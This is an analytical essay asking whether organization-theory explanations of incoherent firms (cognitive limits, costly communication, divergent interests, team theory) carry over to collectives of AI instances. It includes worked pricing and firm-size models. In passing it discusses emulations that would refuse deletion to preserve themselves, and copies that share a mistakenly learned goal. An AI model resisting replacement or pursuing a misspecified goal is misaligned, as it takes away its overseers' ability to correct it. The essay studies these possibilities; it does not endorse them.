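# Do Bounded-Rationality Explanations of Organizational Incoherence Apply to AI Collectives?

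## Why organizations act inconsistently: the bounded-rationality account

Organizational incoherence is a pattern of decisions within one organization that no single consistent set of goals and beliefs would produce. Firms, ministries and hospitals all show it when, for example, one office pays heavily for something that another turns down at a fraction of the price. Since the 1940s, organization theorists have attributed this pattern mostly to three causes: people have limited powers of thought, communication between them is slow and loses information, and they want different things.

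Some forecasters expect sufficiently capable AI systems to behave as coherent maximizers, pursuing one fixed goal in everything they do. Firms look like a counterexample, since a large firm can do far more than any one person but does not pursue any one goal consistently. The strength of this counterexample depends on why firms are incoherent. If the cause is that human beings think slowly and quarrel, a group of AI systems that does neither might be coherent. But AI groups would have the same trouble as firms if incoherence arises because a large problem needs many decision-makers who each see a part of it.

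### What coherence requires

Behaviour has expected-utility coherence when an observer can describe it as maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function, meaning one fixed scoring of outcomes by how good they are. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wrote out the rule. For each available action *a*, list the outcomes *s* that may follow, the probability P(*s*) of each if one takes that action, and its pay-off V(*s*). The action's score is the sum

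Σ P(*s*) × V(*s*)

over all its outcomes, and the rational choice is the action with the highest score. The rule demands a lot of whoever follows it: a definite pay-off for every outcome, a definite probability for each, and a consistent ranking of any outcome against any other.

Suppose a firm's department A pays $5 million for a measure that will avert one accident. In the same year, department B rejects a project that would avert one accident for $1 million, and it has at least four more like it on file. The accidents are equally bad and the engineers' estimates are sound. A's purchase makes sense only if the firm values averting an accident at $5 million or more, and B's refusal only if the firm values it at $1 million or less, so no single value justifies both decisions. The firm also loses by any standard its managers would recognise, because spending A's $5 million on projects like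 B's would avert five accidents instead of one.

The firm's choices would be coherent under a utility function in which an accident in A counts at least five times as much as one in B. Almost any behaviour is coherent under some utility function, so the test can detect incoherence only once we fix which outcomes count as equally good. That is easy here, since presumably nobody on the board thinks a worker in B is worth a fifth of a worker in A. A charge of incoherence is always relative to goals and beliefs that the people in charge would acknowledge.

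Inconsistent pricing is just the easiest kind of inconsistency to measure. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* lists others: an organization assembles its beliefs from sub-departments that use different methods, carries out one policy while another undercuts it, and changes its goals quickly because its sub-units have conflicting plans. The essay contrasts this with the relative unity of a single human mind, but it probably overstates that unity, since psychologists had shown by the 1970s that people's choices also depart widely from the expected-utility rule. Some of an organization's inconsistency therefore comes from its members, and the rest comes from combining them.

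### Cognitive limits

Simon encountered a version of the two-department problem before he had a theory of it. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the recreation programme's purpose and did not seem to be fighting over territory. Yet they argued continually about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. The simple answer in his economics books was to shift money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both.

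The two managers couldn't do that because nobody had a way to measure how spending affected results, and their own rough notions were incompatible. One thought of a playground as a patch of greenery in a crowded city, and the other thought of it as a place where children play with adult guidance. Organization theorists call this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect their actions to the overall goal, they judge those actions by a smaller goal that they can connect them to. Their knowledge, experience and position influence which smaller goal they pick.

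Cases like this supplied the central theme of Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). The 1955 paper then described more exactly how people choose when they can't compute the best option. They satisfice, meaning they set a level that counts as good enough, examine options one after another, and take the first that reaches it. A house seller may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it. Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

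Satisficing can produce almost exactly the inconsistency of the two-department firm. In Simon's model, the "good enough" level, which he called the aspiration level, changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Suppose B's staff have spent years finding safety measures at $200,000 apiece, so they reject a $1 million project as extravagant. A's staff work in an old plant where everything is expensive, so they consider $5 million reasonable. Both departments want fewer accidents, and each applies a sensible rule to its own history, but the firm pays $5 million in department A for the same safety improvement it refused at $1 million in department B.

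Head office could in principle compare the departments' choices, but it would have to search and evaluate every department's options against every other's, and people satisfice to avoid that computation. Simon pointed out that most problems of a firm's internal structure disappear under the classical assumption of unlimited rationality. He attributed much of what organizations do to the discrepancies between people's simplified models and the real situation.

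### Costly communication

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon extended the argument from individuals to the structure around them. Their starting point, as Waites (2026) summarizes it in *Artificial Organisations*, is that no individual has enough attention, memory or computing power to process all the relevant information or predict all the consequences of a choice. Organizations respond by dividing a problem into parts that different people handle (decomposition) and then coordinating the parts.

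Simon illustrated the benefit of decomposition with a parable published in 1962. Two craftsmen build watches of a thousand parts each. One assembles all the parts in a single sequence and has to start again after any interruption. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those at a time, and loses very little work when interrupted. Even with a modest chance of interruption, the second craftsman works about four thousand times faster. Simon called systems with this structure nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions within parts are much stronger than those between them.

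But the weak links between parts also cause inconsistency. Suppose this time that everyone in the firm calculates perfectly and cares only about averting as many accidents as possible for the money. Departments A and B each have a hundred possible projects. Sending two hundred full assessments to head office would take months, so each department sends an average cost. The averages are about equal and don't show B's cheap projects, so head office divides the safety budget evenly. B spends its half on the best projects on its list and rejects the next one, at $1 million, for lack of funds. The only project A can afford costs $5 million.

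In this version, each department acts on local information, which is information that one part of a system has and the others lack when they act. Nobody reasons badly or wants the wrong thing. The arrangement might even be the best one available, if full reports would cost more than the accidents they would prevent. Team theory, the economics of groups whose members share one pay-off function but may have different information, derives specialized decision-making from such communication costs.

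### Divergent interests

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), dropped the assumption that a firm has a common goal. The economist Robert Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their premise: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, owners and others who want different things and stay together because each gets something from the arrangement. In their theory, the executive is a political broker, and cash payments and an agreed overall goal are not enough to settle the conflicts.

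The two departments could still act inconsistently if they could calculate perfectly and had complete information, but their heads wanted different things. Suppose the head of A will take the public blame for any accident there, while the head of B earns a bonus for spending less than budgeted. A buys its $5 million measure and B declines its $1 million project, even though both know exactly what the other is doing.

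Cyert and March give reasons why the chief executive often cannot solve this problem by overruling B. One is that the executive depends on B for the facts. If B's head expects to lose his bonus by reporting honestly, he has a motive to exaggerate the project's cost. The executive expects exaggeration and so discounts all of B's reports, including the true ones. March concluded in 1981 that information is worth considerably less in an organization than it would be if strategic considerations were less pervasive.

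The coalition itself is another obstacle. Its members want something in return for their support, and Gibbons stresses that in Cyert and March's theory much of what they get is policy commitments. The executive may have won A's backing for a merger by promising that nobody will touch A's safety budget. That promise now keeps the executive from moving A's $5 million to B's cheaper projects, and it may do so for years after everyone has forgotten the merger.

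Organizations can keep acting without settling their internal conflicts. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists "quasiresolution of conflict" among the measures it takes from the book, alongside uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organizational learning. March described how such conflicts play out in a 2013 interview with Dong and Workiewicz. Organizations attend to goals in sequence, so some groups get their way today and others tomorrow. They also build buffers that let different parts follow different preferences, with only very weak processes for making those preferences consistent. As a result, the organization's actions need not fit any consistent rationality. In the two-department firm, this would mean a safety drive one year and a savings drive the next, each partly undoing the other.

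### Bounded rationality in the strict sense

People often use "bounded rationality" for this whole family of explanations. Simon's own definition is narrower. In a dictionary entry, Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, applied the term to rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and of computational capacity. Cognitive limits obviously qualify. Costly communication qualifies too, because what it costs to send is what the receiver ends up not knowing. (One could call message costs a feature of the environment instead of the mind, as team theory does. Simon thought that a decision-maker's state of information could equally well go on either side of that line.)

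Divergent interests fall outside the bounded-rationality account because they are a political cause, one that would operate even among people with perfect memories and unlimited computing power. Gibbons asks what makes an organization seem boundedly rational even if its members are not. He identifies bounded rationality as Simon's central concern and conflict of interests as March's, though he grants that each recognized the other's. Simon asks why organizations are more rational than their members, and March asks why they are less so. Gibbons thinks both happen, but if he had to keep one question, he would keep March's because he finds it more useful for understanding real organizations.

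*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on *Administrative Behavior*, makes a similar complaint. Simon wrote in the book that an organization expects its members to orient their behaviour to "organization objectives", and the essay objects that this presupposes the cooperation that needs explaining. I think the objection holds against the 1947 book but is weaker against the Milwaukee case, where Simon looked for a turf war and reported seeing none. Still, the evidence that there was no conflict is one observer's impression of two managers, and Simon himself allowed that self-interest and the drive for power can influence which subgoal somebody adopts.

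For Simon, a department may cling to its subgoal simply because it cannot see the larger problem. In 1975, the economist Oliver Williamson used the similar phrase "subgoal pursuit" for managers who manipulate the system to promote their own interests. A department head could say the same words in the same meeting in either case, which makes it difficult for an outside observer to tell the two apart.

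The distinction matters a great deal for AI, because a change that removes one cause could leave another in place. It can seem to have little practical importance for human firms, where all three causes are nearly always present.

### What an AI collective is

A language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding agents, consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. An instance is one running copy of the model. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, each with its own context, which is the instructions, messages and history available to it. An AI collective is a group of instances working on connected tasks, whether or not they share weights.

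Two instances of one model have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge, skills and response tendencies. Given identical contexts, they would assign the same probabilities to each possible next piece of text, but their outputs could still differ because most systems choose text at random according to those probabilities. Their contexts usually differ. For example, one instance may have read a file that the other has never received, and sharing weights does not give the other instance its contents. As in an office, somebody has to send a message or give both instances access to the file.

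Waites built a system whose agents all ran on Claude 4.5 models but had different roles and information. A Composer drafts documents, a Corroborator checks them against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without access to the sources. The Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, so one agent regularly rejected what another from the same model family had written. Because these observations come from a working system and not a controlled experiment, they can't separate the effect of the different instructions from the effect of the different information. Waites also draws a direct analogy between bounded rationality in people and the context window, the limit on how much text an instance can process at once.

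If two instances of one model ran departments A and B, they would start with the same weights. They might therefore have the same interests, if the interests that matter come from training. But the firm could instruct one instance to prevent accidents and the other to hold down spending, and these instructions would play the same role as the bonus scheme. Even with identical instructions, each instance would have its own department's project list in its context.

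### The question as a test

We can test the competing explanations by removing one cause at a time and checking whether the incoherence disappears. One measure of incoherence is the gap between the prices that different parts of an organization will pay for the same result, which is five to one in the two-department firm. We could then give both departments the same pay-off function and change nothing else. If the gap closes, divergent interests were sustaining it. If it remains, cognitive limits or the effort of communicating can sustain it without any conflict of interest.

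However, if the gap remains after one cause is removed, that cause may still have contributed to it. Each of the three can produce the five-to-one gap alone, as the versions of the firm above show, so removing one may change nothing while another is present. Removing two causes and leaving the third is more informative. For AI collectives, the critical version of this experiment gives every instance the same weights, the same goal and ample computing power, and divides only the information. If the instances still pay $5 million in one place for what they refuse at $1 million in another, the incoherence of firms is partly due to decomposition itself, and more capable members with common interests would not be enough to eliminate it.

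## The argument that AI instances escape these limits, and the argument that they do not

Several writers expect groups of AI copies to do well when somebody divides the information between them, because they think the copies could pool it again almost at once. They also expect the copies to want the same things, and to think far longer about each decision than a human manager can. Their argument comes to three premises, one for each of the usual causes of organizational incoherence:

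1. Cognitive limits: an AI decision-maker can have as much computing power as its owner will pay for. Scarce attention no longer forces an organization to take the first good-enough option or to split its decisions among many people.
2. Costly communication: copies of one model can pass each other everything they know, quickly and without loss. No part of the organization has to act on information that the other parts lack.
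3. Divergent interests: copies of one model start with the same goals, and their owner can keep them that way. No department works for itself.

If all three premises are true, and firms are incoherent for no other reason, a company staffed by copies would behave like a single consistent decision-maker. Critics often grant much of the premise about interests but deny that copying lets an agent with a finite context see the whole of a large problem.

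### From brain emulations to automated firms

The premise about interests appears in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Whole brain emulations are hypothetical software models detailed enough to behave like particular human brains. An owner could save an emulation's state, test its loyalties in staged situations, and then run any number of copies that start with those loyalties. The copies might come to want different things as their experiences diverged, so Shulman proposes that each copy consent to be deleted after a short period of work and be replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state.

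Shulman calls a group of emulations willing to live like this a superorganism, and he thinks competition would favour such groups. For example, an owner could save an emulation at its most alert and start a new copy for every short task, which might raise productivity severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse. In a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to related intelligent programs generally. People already do something a little like this replacement when they close one language model session and open another, since the new instance has the same weights but none of the old one's context.

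The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that such a system is especially good at tasks that divide into parts its members can complete in parallel. The definition is about performance, so a collective could meet it without having consistent goals. It also assumes that work is divided among the members, which might itself cause incoherence.

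In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) combines all three premises by imagining Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, but the AI version could attend to as much as its supply of chips allowed. Copies of it could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. They would exchange internal representations instead of words, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. He also expects no principal-agent problem, in which people hired to serve somebody else's goal pursue their own.

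Patel gave only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way, and he was describing future systems that can do basically anything a person can. Some of his qualifications count against the premises. He expects many of the copies to be specialists, so those copies would no longer be identical. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that firms might want to keep a narrow channel between copies, because having to compress a message can turn information into insight. If so, the best-run AI firm would deliberately lose some information, and its copies would still hold different information.

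The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) make a more cautious version of the case in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They write that the obstacles to unlimited growth in human firms "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People can put only so much into words per hour, and most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. Designers could in principle give AI agents a reward function that removes the temptation to shirk.

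But Hadfield and Koh also explain why designers may fail at this. Nobody can specify a reward completely, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, so a developer cannot be sure what an agent is optimizing. They also say developers now typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. An agent trained on that goal would work poorly with one trained to hold down spending. Copies of a single model, though, would probably share any mistaken goal they learned in training. That would be bad for the owner but wouldn't make the group less coherent.

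### A model of firm size

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by economists and an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most exact case that AI instances escape these limits. It gives three reasons why human organizations become less productive as they grow: finite attention and memory, knowledge that people can pass on only as lossy summaries, and private career concerns. These reasons match the three causes almost one for one. The paper argues that copies of a model need not have any of these limits, because they have the same weights, can hand over their complete working state and can carry out a common objective.

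Their model then works out how large a firm should be. In the paper's worked example, a firm with *m* workers produces, per worker,

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m).

L is the workers' competence at their tasks. The exponential term is the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off, and φ sets the size of that gain. The term (1+m)^y is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' output. The last term, 1/(1+m), is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. The result then depends on *y*, the workers' average ability to coordinate, which covers shared norms and the effort of communicating as well as conflicts of interest.

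When *y* is below 1, the loss of attention eventually outweighs what colleagues contribute. Taking the logarithm of the formula and setting its slope to zero gives the size at which output per worker peaks:

best size = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75. In their example, human specialists have a *y* of 0.75, which makes the best firm size 6. Six programmers produce 5.0 units each in one firm and 3.6 each working alone. Twelve in one firm would produce only 4.8 each, so they do better as two firms of six. Human coordinators, who are bad at programming and writing but good at getting others to work together, have a *y* of 0.97. If a whole workforce coordinated that well, the best size would be about 57. At 0.99 it would be 174, so small improvements greatly increase the best size when *y* is close to 1. At exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising with firm size towards a ceiling,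 and above 1 it rises without limit.

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence. Making every agent twice as good at its task doubles output but leaves that size unchanged. In this model, AI organizations could therefore outgrow human ones only through better coordination, not through more intelligence in the ordinary sense.

Imas and colleagues think current AI systems coordinate fairly poorly and place them below the threshold, citing high failure rates in teams of AI agents. They call whether any system will cross the threshold "an empirical question". They also call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and present their scenarios as consequences of assumptions, not forecasts.

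Even an AI firm well above the threshold might be incoherent, because the model measures returns to scale rather than coherence. A firm whose output per worker rises every time it doubles in size could still pay $5 million in department A for a safety improvement that department B rejects at $1 million, as long as the gains from size exceed the waste. Conversely, a two-person workshop can be perfectly consistent and gain nothing from growing. And because *y* combines all three causes in one number, a higher *y* could mean that agents exchange information better or that they quarrel less.

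### Why a finite context could bring the limits back

The argument that AI instances do not escape these limits is that each instance can take in only so much at once. A typical context window in 2025 held about 200,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or several hundred to a couple of thousand pages. A large firm produces far more than that, so it has to divide the material among instances. Each instance decides from its own share, plus whatever the others send it or it looks up. Two instances with the same weights and goal can therefore make choices that don't fit together, if the material they are missing would have changed their decisions.

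Lossless copying does not solve this. Suppose a thousand instances each have a full context of a million tokens, with no overlap, for a total of a billion tokens. Any instance could send its entire context to any other in moments, but the receiver has room for only a thousandth of the total and its context is already full, so the bottleneck moves from sending to reading. Someone therefore has to summarize, and whoever writes the summary has to decide what matters to the reader without knowing everything the reader knows.

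A shared database would help with the easy cases. The instance running department A could search for any cheaper safety project in the firm before spending $5 million, and it would find B's. It's much harder to search for a fact whose importance nobody has noticed. B's project might be cheap only if A's plant closes for a week in March, and neither instance would think to ask the other. So the finite context should matter more when there are more such connections between the parts of the problem. If the parts hardly affect each other, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, good search may be enough.

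Defenders of the escape argument can answer that contexts will grow, but the premise about cognitive limits requires capacity to grow faster than the problem does, and more computing power doesn't guarantee that. AI firms would presumably use their extra capacity to do more, and each new activity creates facts that bear on the others. If a company runs ten times as many instances, each with a context ten times as long, its contexts hold a hundred times as much in total, and each instance can see a smaller fraction of it.

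In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) grants that AI collectives lack the social side of human organizations, since agents don't defend their status, form coalitions or build careers. But Liu argues from organization theory that a group of agents still has to divide work, hand over partial results and check them. Liu uses "contextual transaction cost" to mean the burden of making information usable across these boundaries, which includes processing time, omissions from summaries, gradual shifts in meaning and verification. For instance, a planner has to divide the task in a way the solver can use, and the solver has to give a reviewer enough evidence to judge the answer. A group outperforms a simpler arrangement only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed this burden, the price of computing and the risks of poor oversight combined.

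This inequality is useful mainly as a list of what to measure, because its terms could favor either side for any particular group. It also shows that the premise about interests can be true while the premise about communication is false. Liu describes how this can cause trouble even when no single message looks wrong. Agents treat a compressed summary as authoritative, so every later decision omits whatever the summary left out.

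### Whether shared goals are enough, and whether they last

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the premise about interests. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains but doubts how much shared values contribute to it, since agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate very poorly. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms, and that they already work among people who want different things.

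Hanson also doubts that the values would stay matched. He says Shulman's argument seems to assume that a mind's values are like a small file, which is very easy to copy into every part of a large system. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, parts that adapt to different local circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of resources. As evidence, he notes that a brain usually has more unified values than a family, and a firm more than a nation. This is weak evidence about software that can copy itself exactly, because organisms and institutions cannot do so.

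His best point is that Shulman's remedy for divergent interests makes communication harder. Replacing each copy after a short time keeps the copies' goals the same, but it also discards what each one learned on the job. A copy that runs for months can become an expert on department B, but its values have time to drift. If the owner instead replaces it every hour, each successor has to learn B's history from notes, and the firm is back to communicating through summaries.

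Patel proposes to solve problems like this by merging: a central AI would send out specialized copies and then reabsorb what they had learned, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to merge minds that have adapted to different tasks, and that a single version good at the average task may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Neither demonstrates whether such merging is technically possible. For language models whose weights stay fixed during use, most of what an instance learns is in its context and notes, so for now it has to pass this on as text.

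### Can AI bring dispersed knowledge to the centre?

In economics, the disagreement about communication goes back at least to 1945, when Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the knowledge needed is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances and cannot put much of it into words. If AI could get all of a firm's knowledge to one decision-maker in time, local information would no longer be a source of incoherence.

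Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens both obstacles that kept decisions local. It can turn unspoken know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process more data. One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if she owns her café, since she could then profit from that knowledge without the chain. Unless software can record what she knows, it is more efficient for her to own the café. Once it can, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés together.

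They also model the limit on processing. Suppose a chain has N cafés and headquarters can process information about K of them. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the undirected return that she could earn without headquarters. If the cafés are alike, central ownership produces more value whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

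With ten cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can process only two of them, central direction has to multiply returns more than 6.2 times to meet the condition. If headquarters can process all ten, 1.25 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralizing might be worthwhile at lower multiples too. More processing power makes the condition easier to meet, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that transformative AI would centralize decisions considerably.

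They point to retailing as an early sign. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The example shows that a company can centralise routine decisions once it can forecast customer numbers. Baking schedules are a fairly easy case, though, because the same few facts matter in every shop.

Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that recording knowledge is only part of the difficulty, because much of it does not exist until somebody acts. A customer may not know what she would pay for a cold drink until she has walked five miles on a hot day and sees one for sale. Department B may not know what its safety project will cost until it asks for bids. No database contains these facts beforehand, and headquarters cannot calculate them with certainty from old records. On this view, AI can process information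 extremely well and still not solve Hayek's problem. Some of these economists add that planning inside a firm works only because outside markets supply prices. Patel accepts something close to this when he writes that a firm's internal plans need profits and losses to correct them.

The Hayekian reply is stronger against a central plan than against a central decision-maker that keeps learning. B's instance could ask for bids in the morning, and headquarters could have the answer a second later. Coherence therefore depends mainly on whether each new fact reaches the other decision-makers before they act on outdated information, and whether they have the capacity to consider it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect some decisions to remain local even in an economy run entirely by AI, because signals take time to travel and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. They also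 note that machines multiply the contingencies that other machines have to plan for. Faster communication would shorten the time during which parts of a firm know different things, but this would help less if the parts also acted faster.

### What the answer means for forecasts of coherence

If none of the three causes applies to AI, firms are not a counterexample to the forecast that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. Removing this counterexample would not add evidence for the forecast, which would still be only as probable as its supporting arguments make it.

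If the causes of incoherence in human firms also apply to AI collectives, firms are relevant evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on which causes apply. Suppose shared weights remove conflicts of interest but instances still act on local information. Then only the incoherence that local information causes in firms carries over. That could be most of firms' incoherence if Simon was right about what limits organizations, or a modest part if March was right that conflicts of interest cause more of it.

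Evidence about single models doesn't settle the matter either. Hadfield and Koh cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' choices were consistent with expected-utility maximization, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenge the idea that models' preferences are stable. Hadfield and Koh judge the evidence insufficient even for current models. Even if each instance were perfectly consistent, the instances could still form an inconsistent firm if their contexts differed.

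Copies might also be coherent because they make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make correlated errors, which do not cancel out as independent people's errors tend to. Suppose both departments' instances overestimate the harm of an accident by a factor of three. The firm then spends too much on safety in both departments, but it passes the test for coherence because it pays the same price in each.

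A collective could also fall between a coherent maximizer and a firm at odds with itself, wasting much of its effort while steadily pursuing one goal. Suppose both departments want only to prevent accidents, and each receives half of a $10 million budget. A prevents one accident for $5 million, and B prevents five at $1 million each. If enough projects like B's were available, the firm could have prevented ten accidents by giving B the whole budget. It achieved 40% less than it could have and fails the price test badly, but it still reduced accidents and spent all its money on the same goal.

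A human firm with a political conflict can look similar from outside in any one year, but it responds differently when somebody points out the waste. If the departments share a goal, A's instance has no reason to resist giving its money to B, and the firm improves as fast as the information spreads, whereas a manager protecting A's budget will argue rather than give up the money. Agents with a common goal can still undo each other's work by accident, as when one deletes a file that another needs, but neither has a motive to do it again.

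This middle case may be nearly as serious as full coherence for anyone worried about AI systems that persistently pursue a bad goal. A group that loses 40% of its effort to poor coordination can make up the loss by running more copies, if copies are cheap. An owner who valued a stable goal above efficiency could deliberately create such a collective by replacing instances as often as Shulman suggests and accepting that what they had learned would be lost.

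## Theory of agents with one goal and different information

Team theory shows how a group can waste effort even when all its members want the same thing. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) called a team "a particularly simple form of organization" and studied it as a first step towards organizations in general. A team is simple because nobody in it has a motive to lie, shirk or protect a budget.

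Team theory therefore models the critical experiment for AI collectives, in which the members differ only in what they know. Their decisions still often don't fit together, and the theory gives a formula for how much the team loses.

### The parts of a team problem

The mathematics dates from Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1962. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, set out the parts of a team problem compactly. It starts from a state of the world, *s*, which nobody knows completely, and adds four things:

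- The payoff function gives the value to the team of every combination of actions in every state.
- The information structure specifies what each member learns in each state. Member *i* learns η*ᵢ*(*s*), which may be one number, a report or nothing.
- A decision rule, δ*ᵢ*, tells member *i* what to do for each thing that member might learn.
- The best team rule is the set of decision rules, one per member, that gives the highest expected payoff.

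The team chooses all the rules together, before anyone learns anything. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) added a condition he called informational feasibility, which means that a decision cannot depend on more information than the person making it has. Only this condition distinguishes a team from a single decision-maker who takes several actions.

Groves and Radner illustrated their model with a systems engineer who has a set of computers and some communication channels of limited capacity, and who programs the computers to maximize the output of the whole system. This describes an AI collective fairly well, except that nobody writes an instance's decision rule by hand. Training and instructions produce the rule, which may not be the best one.

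### Two managers who each know one number

Suppose a firm has a northern shop and a southern shop, and each manager sets a price. Let *x*₁ be the number of dollars by which the ideal price in the north differs from the usual price, and *x*₂ the same for the south. The northern manager changes the price by *a*₁ and the southern manager by *a*₂. Customers resent paying different prices in the two shops, so the firm also wants the changes to be close to each other. Both managers want to minimize

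(*a*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *x*₂)² + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The first two terms measure how badly each price suits its town. The last measures the mismatch between the shops, and *c* sets how much that mismatch matters. The numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each manager sees only the number for their own town.

If the managers pooled their information, they could choose the best pair of prices for every pair of numbers. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each price gives

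*a*₁ − *x*₁ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0 and *a*₂ − *x*₂ + *c*(*a*₂ − *a*₁) = 0.

The solution for the north is *a*₁ = ((1 + *c*)*x*₁ + *cx*₂)/(1 + 2*c*), and the solution for the south is the same with *x*₁ and *x*₂ swapped. The loss is then *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/(1 + 2*c*). Since (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² averages 2, the expected loss is 2*c*/(1 + 2*c*), which is 2/3 when *c* = 1. Even perfectly informed managers cannot reduce the loss to zero, because the best prices for the two towns usually differ.

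Without pooling, the northern manager doesn't know *a*₂ and has to use its average instead. The southern manager has the same problem, and the two conditions hold together only if both price changes average zero. The northern condition then becomes *a*₁ − *x*₁ + *ca*₁ = 0, so the best separate rule is

*a*₁ = *x*₁/(1 + *c*), and likewise *a*₂ = *x*₂/(1 + *c*).

When *c* = 1, each manager makes half the change their own town wants. The expected loss under this rule is 2*c*/(1 + *c*), which equals 1 when *c* = 1.

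If both managers set the price their own town wants, the prices suit both towns perfectly, but the average loss from the mismatch between the prices is 2*c*. When *c* = 1, that loss is 2, the same as if the managers never changed a price.

Subtracting the pooled loss from the loss under the best separate rule gives the cost of local information:

gap = 2*c*²/((1 + *c*)(1 + 2*c*)).

| *c* | Each manager matches their own town | Best separate rule | Pooled information | Gap |
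|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.98 | 0.995 | 0.985 |

The gap vanishes as *c* goes to 0, because each manager can then ignore the other shop. As *c* grows, the gap approaches 1, because the shops have to charge almost the same price. Managers who cannot talk can only be sure of agreeing on the usual price, which loses 2. With pooled information, they can agree on the average of the prices the two towns want, which loses 1.

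### Why the team looks incoherent

Suppose *c* is still 1 and both towns would accept a price one dollar higher, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. Each manager raises the price by 50 cents, and the firm loses 0.25 in each shop, or 0.5 in total. If both had raised the price by a dollar, the prices would have suited their towns and matched each other, and the firm would have lost nothing.

No value of *c* justifies the smaller increases, because the larger ones are at least as good in every respect. An auditor who visited both shops afterwards might guess that head office had mistakenly believed that both towns wanted 50 cents more, since one person with that belief would have chosen these prices. But each manager knew that their own town wanted a full dollar. Someone with the firm's goal who knew either of those facts would not have chosen both prices, whatever else they believed, so this is organizational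 incoherence in the full sense.

On another day the north wants a dollar more and the south wants no change. The northern manager raises the price by 50 cents and the southern manager leaves it alone. The auditor estimates how much each manager seems to care about mismatch by dividing the gap between the shop's price and the price its town wants by the difference between the two shops' prices. She gets 0.50/0.50 in the north, which implies that *c* is 1, and 0/0.50 in the south, which implies that *c* is 0. This is the same kind of inconsistency as a firm paying $5 million in one department for what it refuses at $1 million in another, even though both managers here want the same thing.

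### Why its rule is still the best one available

On the day when both towns want a dollar more, the northern manager knows only that *x*₁ = 1. The south might want an increase, a cut or no change. Given that uncertainty, the firm's expected loss is 1 if the north raises its price by 50 cents and 1.5 if it raises it by a full dollar. The full dollar would be better on days when the south also wants one, but the northern manager would need to know *x*₂ to raise the price by a dollar only on those days, so that rule is not informationally feasible.

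The two managers cannot do better by changing their rules together either. Any other pair of rules consists of the best pair plus some deviations, *e*₁ and *e*₂, where *e*₁ can depend only on *x*₁ and *e*₂ only on *x*₂. The expected loss is then

2*c*/(1 + *c*) + E[*e*₁²] + E[*e*₂²] + *c*E[(*e*₁ − *e*₂)²],

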